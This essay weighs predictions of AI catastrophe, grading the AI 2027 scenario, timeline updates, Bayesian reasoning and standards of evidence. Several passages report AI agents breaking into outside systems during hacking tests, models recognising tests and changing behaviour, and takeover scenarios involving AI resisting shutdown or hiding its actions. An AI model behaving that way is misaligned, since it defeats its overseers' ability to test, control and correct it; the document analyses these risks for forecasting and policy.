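FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found an "unnerving number of parallels" with the scenario after a year. The review is only partly an outside check, because FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the scenario's timeline research. But it had been the most sceptical contributor, with a median date of 2032 for AI that could outperform the best programmers. In the update, its reviewer moved that date to 2031.

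Some of these parallels are loose. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety, whereas the Pentagon designated a whole company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use. A judge blocked the designation. The reviewer admits it is hard to measure how many details of a story came true. Readers notice matches more easily than the many things a story left out.

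An independent public tracker is more systematic. It follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, and in 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The scenario will have been right on 27 of the 44 testable predictions (61%) if all the emerging ones fail, and on 40 (91%) if they all come true. Both figures count predictions that are on track or ahead of schedule as right.

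The tracker's creator thinks risks are arriving before the general abilities that were expected to produce them. The main example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which by April 2026 had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software without human help. The tracker matches this to a prediction about Agent-2 in early 2027, so it counts the result as about a year early. FutureSearch compares it with a sentence about hacking in late 2025, which would make it a few months late.

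Revenue predictions are easier to check. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that revenue has been well above what the scenario predicted, and ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. The revenue figures in the table are annualised, so they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened | Timing |
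|---|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 74.5% | Late |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 | Four months late |
| Leading company earning $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| Leading company earning $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Early |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months ahead | Wrong |
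| China pools its AI companies by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 | Late or wrong |

The authors think their biggest error was overestimating how much public concern about AI would grow, since it had hardly risen on the survey measure they chose. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, but they doubt that any real company is. Neither mistake is reassuring, because less public concern means less pressure to slow down, and weak security makes it easier for others to steal a dangerous model.

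### Timelines that moved both ways

As events lagged behind the scenario in 2025, its forecasts shifted to later dates. In 2026 they shifted back to earlier dates. The table gives the median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
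| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the April change. FutureSearch reports that the main reasons were better coding agents and faster growth in METR's task lengths, which were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Others changed their minds in the same way. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), AI podcast host Rob Wiblin says that his earlier explanation of why timelines were getting longer might be the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

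The largest change came in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which would put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All six authors now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI in 2027 could replace a company's entire human research staff.

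In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They accept that the miss was due to an error in the model rather than chance. The model underestimated the speed-up, but a model that can be so wrong after three months is a weak guide to the next year and could err in either direction.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end the same calculation gives a multiplier of only 1.2. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but now thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration (*I don't expect superintelligence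 in 2027*, 2026).

AI is far behind the scenario on another measure, the length of the real-world tasks it can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. The tasks that AI completed 80% of the time were less than a hundredth as long as the scenario's curve implies. Real work is messier than the tasks in most tests, so this comparison is a good reason to doubt that test scores translate directly into finished research. AI could still be speeding up research, because completing many short tasks can save a great deal of time.

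### What forecasters expected of 2025

*AI 2027* is one story by a few people, but a survey by AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. The participants were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

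| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
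| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, especially compared with those of the 2022 tournament, whose participants had badly underestimated AI. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were less accurate. Participants underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and overestimated public concern threefold. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later.

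### How much a correct prediction should count

Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to a "catastrophe model" of AI, in which it ends civilisation, and 95% to a "benign model", in which it does not. The catastrophe model gave fast progress in coding a 70% chance, and the benign model gave it 50%. After seeing fast progress, the person should believe the catastrophe model with probability:

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.069

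How much an event should change belief in catastrophe depends on how much more likely the event was under one model than under the other. In an example with invented figures, belief starts at 5%, rises to only about 7% if the predicted fast progress occurs, and falls to 3% if progress is slow.

| Observation | Chance under the catastrophe model | Chance under the benign model | Belief in catastrophe afterwards |
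|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress in coding | 70% | 50% | 7% |
| The same, if the benign model relied on slow progress | 70% | 10% | 27% |
| An AI that survives a determined attempt to shut it down | 50% | 5% | 34% |

The second row removes most of the argument for anyone who felt safe because they thought AI would stall, and they should be considerably more worried. It is weaker evidence against *AI as Normal Technology*, whose argument rests on slow adoption rather than slow progress.

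Ten independent successes like the one in the first row would raise a belief from 5% to 60%. But the successes of *AI 2027* are no more independent than the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were, so together they may be worth little more than one or two independent successes. Any update also has to include the misses.

"AI 2027" has two endings, one in which everybody dies and one in which people survive. They share every event until autumn 2027, so the predictions graded so far can't show which ending is more likely. The results support the scenario's account of how fast AI would develop, but they can't yet test its account of how AI would get out of control.

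The two kinds of model differ partly on whether an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. Lifland and colleagues assume that it will. Tadepalli replies that many people with longer timelines expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow this down, and that METR's report contains no evidence on this. If AI researchers become superhuman in 2027 but medicine, management and robotics improve slowly, one of the main steps in the catastrophe model will have failed.

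The benign and catastrophe views also differ on whether developers can keep AI under control. On the benign view, developers will find and correct bad behaviour in weak systems, so serious incidents should become rarer as models improve, including in ordinary use. On the catastrophe view, stronger models will hide their behaviour better and corrections will stop working. The two views also differ on how people will respond to warning signs. In the race ending, managers see evidence that their AI has the wrong goals and carry on, whereas on the benign view we would expect them to stop.

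### When models left the test

During 2026, AI models from several companies entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI with human feedback, discussed that incident in a lecture and said that recent events were "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

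Sceptics can answer that the AI models were pursuing tasks people had given them, that the companies discovered the intrusions, and that none of the incidents led to a lasting loss of control. Clumsy intrusions that people later stop are also to be expected under the benign model, because the technology is new and poorly secured. If they were twice as likely under the catastrophe model as under the benign one, someone who gave the catastrophe model a 5% probability would raise it to about 9.5%.

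Reassuring tests may count for even less. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Suppose that a dangerous model would pass a safety test 90% of the time because it recognised the test, while a safe one would pass 99% of the time. A pass would then lower a 5% belief that the model is dangerous only to 4.6%, while a failure would raise it to 34%. The danger can still be disproved, because passes count a little and add up if the tests are different enough. But behaviour in ordinary use is better evidence, because models then have no sign that they are being tested.

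### A prediction for November 2029

Christiano made the most prominent recent prediction of catastrophe on 9 November 2026, when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals make the important decisions on Earth, and anyone who wants to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

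A week later he gave more figures in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that METR's findings and hundreds of new mathematical results from AI had influenced Christiano's view.

| Christiano's forecast | Condition | Due |
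|---|---|---|
| Takeover "something like a coin flip" | AI develops as fast as possible | November 2029 |
| Takeover risk nearer 10% than 1% | None | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance | Developers do not slow down | November 2027 |

These forecasts are probabilities, so three years without a takeover would not disprove them in the way that ten years without a nuclear explosion would disprove Snow's prediction. If developers go at full speed, Christiano puts the chance of no takeover by November 2029 at 50%, while a sceptic might put it at 99%. If no takeover happens by then, the result will favour the sceptic by about two to one. A first year without a takeover will favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to one, if the sceptic also puts that year's risk at 1% or less.

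We will learn more, and sooner, from the forecast of superintelligence. If a sceptic gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving by November 2027 and it does, the evidence will favour Christiano's forecast over the sceptic's by about 17 to one. If it doesn't arrive by then and developers haven't slowed down, the evidence will favour the sceptic's by about 1.5 to one. This would test Christiano's view of how fast AI is improving, but not whether people could control a superintelligence.

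Evidence for his prediction of a takeover could appear before anyone loses control. AI systems might keep operating after people try to shut them down, conceal what they are doing in ordinary use, or gain access to money and computers that their owners can't take back. It would count against his prediction if very capable systems ran for a year or two in important jobs and outsiders with full access found that such behaviour was rare and easy to correct.

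If governments force developers to slow down, the coin-flip forecast will never apply. Christiano's supporters could then credit the slowdown with preventing disaster, and his critics could say there had been no danger. As with the Y2K bug, the best evidence would come from places that took fewer precautions, such as a country or company that did not slow down.

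## What standard of evidence should a prediction of civilisation-scale harm meet?

Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds of an AI takeover is a personal judgement, so other people can't check it step by step. For a few other dangers to civilisation, scientists have produced calculations that outsiders could check. These cases show how strict a standard of evidence can be, and why even a careful calculation may deserve less trust than its answer suggests.

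### Three dangers that scientists could calculate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain how astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, even though nobody has ever seen it happen. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as asteroids get bigger, so they can extend the pattern to the largest ones. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. Astronomers can also track individual asteroids. In February 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 reached 3.1%, then fell to almost zero within about a week as astronomers measured its path more precisely.

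In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion and ignite the whole atmosphere. Early calculations reassured them, and they tested the bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report at the Los Alamos laboratory. Such a fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Losses were about 1.6 times gains at the temperature where the margin was narrowest, and only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce that temperature.

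"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, found that a nuclear explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Hans Bethe, who had made some of the early calculations, later said that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. But the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million.

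Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, praise a safety analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for giving three arguments, so that a mistake in one would not undermine the conclusion. First, several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if those theories are wrong, the black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and charged black holes must be harmless because cosmic rays would have been creating them and trapping them inside the Earth for billions of years. Third, if the black holes lose their charge, those created by cosmic rays should have destroyed very dense stars, yet astronomers have observed such stars that are very old. Any black hole that grew too slowly to destroy those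 stars would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the Earth.

An earlier safety argument for an American collider was more fragile. It put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than one in 500 million a year, but it needed about 30 steps, and a mistake in any of them could have invalidated the result. Ord and colleagues point out that even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument is wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case left out the effect of survivorship. They corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. If Thomas is right that survival is evidence of safety, a smaller correction was needed, but the specialists had still overlooked the question.

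### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, which gives:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "if". Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The total is then:

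0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

Some published odds of disaster are far lower than anyone's confidence in the underlying science could justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of black-hole odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one). If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the physics was wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10⁻¹². That is still tiny, but it is more than 10²⁸ times the odds Mangano gave. Bethe's claim that igniting the atmosphere was impossible has the same limitation, because it means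 only that the risk is zero if his physics is right.

It is hard to know how often careful arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they checked them all as closely as the best journals do. Mistakes in simple arithmetic are common even when lives depend on it. Hospital staff, for example, get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out. In 1954 the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. Before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that it was 20–40 million years old.

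The method is weakest in estimating the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, that probability would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overconfident to assume this without further argument. Many physicists would think the limit is easily met, because a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the experiment dangerous. Nobody has the data to settle this, but the formula at least shows where they disagree.

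The formula limits confident predictions of doom in the same way. Suppose someone has an argument that AI will certainly end civilisation, and thinks the risk would be 5% if the argument were wrong. To put the overall risk at 99%, as Yampolskiy does, they would have to be about 99% sure of the argument. If they were only 70% sure, the total would be:

0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 5% = 71.5%

Few arguments about the behaviour of future machines, companies and governments deserve even 70% confidence. That includes the argument that the risk is effectively zero because people will always control AI. Even if there is only a 10% chance that this argument is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is at least 0.1%. Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong moves any extreme estimate towards what a person would believe without the argument, but makes much less difference to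 estimates such as 5% or 10%.

### Does splitting an argument into steps lower the answer?

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is a good test, because Carlsmith published a probability and a reason for each of its six premises:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The table gives the chance that each premise is false, assuming the earlier ones are true, and Carlsmith's main reason for doubting it.

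| Premise | Chance that it is false | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build such systems by 2070 | 35% | AI may progress too slowly |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 20% | Collections of specialised tools may do the work without making plans of their own |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 60% | Training may remove most power-seeking, and testing may reveal the rest |
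| Systems that seek power cause over $1 trillion of damage | 35% | Smaller accidents would come first and prompt a response |
| This disempowers nearly everyone permanently | 60% | $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the problem would still have to grow enormously |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 5% | Some people expect advanced AI to create a good future anyway |

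One objection to splitting a claim into steps is that it makes the estimated probability too low. Carlsmith discusses this problem, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything almost certain, so every extra step lowers the estimate. If someone divided a true claim into 20 steps and gave each a 95% chance, they would end up with 36%. They may also treat related steps as independent, which may have been Nate Silver's mistake about Trump. And the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore says his method gives a lower bound.

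But people can overestimate the probability of a scenario when they judge it as a whole. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them. People can overlook how many things have to go wrong in a vivid story, and separating the steps makes them easier to notice.

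Carlsmith tried to test for the bias by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. But he admits he was already used to thinking in six steps, and he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. A better test would give the long and short versions to different people.

The range of possible answers is a bigger problem. When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest values he found plausible, the total varied from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying the premises' probabilities magnifies modest disagreements about each one. Six premises at 46% each give 1%, while six at 86% each give 40%. A small change of mind can therefore explain his revision from 5% to more than 10% in 2022. Raising each of the first five numbers by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, would be enough. Carlsmith did not publish new figures for the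 separate premises with this revision, so readers can't tell which estimates he had changed.

### Who should have to prove their case?

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government must be able to justify its policies to the people they burden. They cite the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, officials who want to stop companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download need better grounds than a forecaster's intuition. A forecaster could support a prediction with similar past events or a reliable theory, as astronomers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither exists for extinction from AI, so forecasts of it rest on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

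Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is a good argument against basing costly laws on one survey or one person's probability estimate. But AI companies also impose risks on people who may not have agreed to them. If reasonable people disagree about whether a system could kill them, its developer owes them a justification too. The principle gives no reason to require one only from the government.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that anyone who predicts that AI will transform society has to argue that machines can be intelligent and that we could recognise it, that history follows stable patterns over very long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all three. This kind of forecast dates back at least to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extended the growth of coal production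 into a general law of accelerating progress and in 1909 predicted that progress would approach infinity by 2025. Sceptics have also relied on simple curves. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of exponential forecasts, suggested that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

People who claim only that a catastrophe is possible need less evidence. Carlsmith's argument needs AI systems to become good enough at planning, science and persuasion by 2070, which he gives a 65% chance instead of assuming. It doesn't need machines to have real understanding or progress to accelerate forever. Fisher and Severini accept that modest versions of the prediction are easier to defend. They also warn that belief in the inevitability of powerful AI encourages companies and states to race towards it, which is a reason to be careful with even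 sincere predictions.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a risk. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 when cold weather stiffened its rubber seals. Engineers had warned against launching, but NASA officials objected and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer.

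Price suggests that commercial flying, with perhaps one serious accident in 10 million flights, gives a rough upper limit for an acceptable risk to humanity. This limit is 30 times stricter than the one Buck attributed to Compton. At present, no argument about AI could show that the risk is this low. If the case for safety had even a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of catastrophe in that event would have to be below one in 100,000. Price's rule is more useful as a reason to investigate a danger than as a reason to ban everything that fails the test.

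Critics of this position worry about "Pascal's mugging", in which someone invents a disaster so terrible that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that those probabilities have no sound basis, so the reply assumes what they dispute. Ord and colleagues have a better answer. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. A scenario therefore has to explain how the harm would happen before its size counts, and the AI scenarios do at least propose mechanisms.

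### Waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can stop people from collecting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that could later count against them in court. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to study.

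Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. The comparison shows why we should be suspicious when an industry asks for more research, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. By 1965 doctors had large studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on extinction from AI. The Y2K bug is a precedent that favours those calling for more evidence, since Quiggin showed that better use of the evidence available in 1999 could have saved a lot of money.

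Their practical proposal avoids part of this dispute. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, much as a ban on a food ingredient differs from a requirement to print nutritional information. They argue that weak evidence may be a good reason to delay a ban but is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, paying for independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and Britain only one. The measures take up companies' time and may lead to stricter rules later, but they would also help to show that the risk was small, if it was.

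*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence is already strong for some risks, such as fraud and hacking. For risks from more capable future systems, it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report concluded that AI systems at the time were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways.

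That assessment used evidence published before December 2025. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, cited recent escapes and cyberattacks by AI agents and called for immediate action. Official summaries of the evidence can therefore go out of date within months.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The same is true of many technologies, so the statement gives little indication of how large the risk is. Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two reports and his speech are not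 three independent opinions, although many other experts contributed to both reports.

### Believing a prediction and acting on it

Some of these disagreements disappear once we separate what to believe from what to do. Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. Emergency doctors treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one could be fatal. Courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent people. A doctor can treat a patient who is only 5% likely to be having a heart attack, and a jury can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, without changing their estimates of the facts. Fisher and Severini mainly ask what we should believe, while Price, like Casper and colleagues, mainly asks what we should do.

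A precaution is worth its cost if:

chance of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 quadrillion, or about $120,000 for each person alive. A reporting rule that cost $1 billion and removed 1% of the risk would be worth having if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.01%. A long halt to AI development that cost $5 trillion and removed half of the risk would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 1%. A government that accepted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% from the 2022 tournament would adopt the reporting rule but not the halt. If it accepted the specialists' 3%, it would adopt either. People who disagree about the probability can therefore still agree on cheap precautions.

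Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They favour policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Incident reports would probably qualify, because they also help to prevent ordinary fraud and hacking. But one of their readers pointed out that a policy chosen this way might be far too weak if the risk is high.

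The sum also depends on how much of the risk a policy removes, and the evidence for that is usually no better than the evidence for the catastrophe itself. If the reporting rule removed only 0.01% of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 1%, the same threshold as for the halt. A halt that let a more reckless country take the lead might increase the risk, in which case no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

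### Six requirements

Together, the arguments suggest five requirements for believing a prediction of civilisation-scale harm and one more for acting on it. The table applies them to Carlsmith's argument.

| Requirement | Does Carlsmith's argument meet it? |
|---|---|
| Name the outcome, how it would happen and by when | Mostly. It has a deadline of 2070, but some premises are too vague to score |
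| Give public reasons for each probability | Mostly. Each has a reason, but the forecast of AI progress relies on work published elsewhere |
| Allow separately for model error | Partly. Carlsmith includes general doubts in his numbers but does not give them a figure |
| Have support from independent people or methods | Weakly. Other people reach very different totals |
| Make early predictions that could fail | Partly. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents first, and $1 trillion of damage would be easy to recognise |
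| For action, show that the proposed policy would reduce the risk | No. He deliberately leaves policies out |

Of the requirements for belief, independent support is the furthest from being met. Carlsmith says that most of the people he discusses these issues with are already worried about them, and that he worked for an organisation concerned with the same risks. Other reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to his premises reached overall estimates ranging from far below 0.01% to more than 75%. Astronomers who disagree about an asteroid's path can measure it again, but no similar measurement would resolve the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers.

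Allowing for errors in his argument changes his estimate less than one might expect. Suppose the argument has a 30% chance of being badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 1%, the total falls from about 5% to about 4%. If it is 20%, because he has overlooked other routes to disaster, the total rises to almost 10%. A reader who gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, and sees almost no risk otherwise, still ends up with a risk of about 0.5%.

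The 10% figure needs some caution, because anyone could invent a six-step story and assign it the same probability. Most detailed stories about the future deserve a much lower one. Carlsmith's argument deserves a higher probability than most because Carlsmith identifies its weak points and critics have examined each step for years without finding a simple mistake. The argument gives good grounds for treating the risk as more than negligible, but not for choosing between 1% and 10%.

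People who say the risk is negligible should meet the same requirements. They need to say which of Carlsmith's premises fails and why, how sure they are, and what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Policy claims need evidence too. People who want to halt AI development have to show that a halt would work, and those who say it would backfire also have to support their claim. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say that restrictions would increase the risk, but they left the argument for a later essay.
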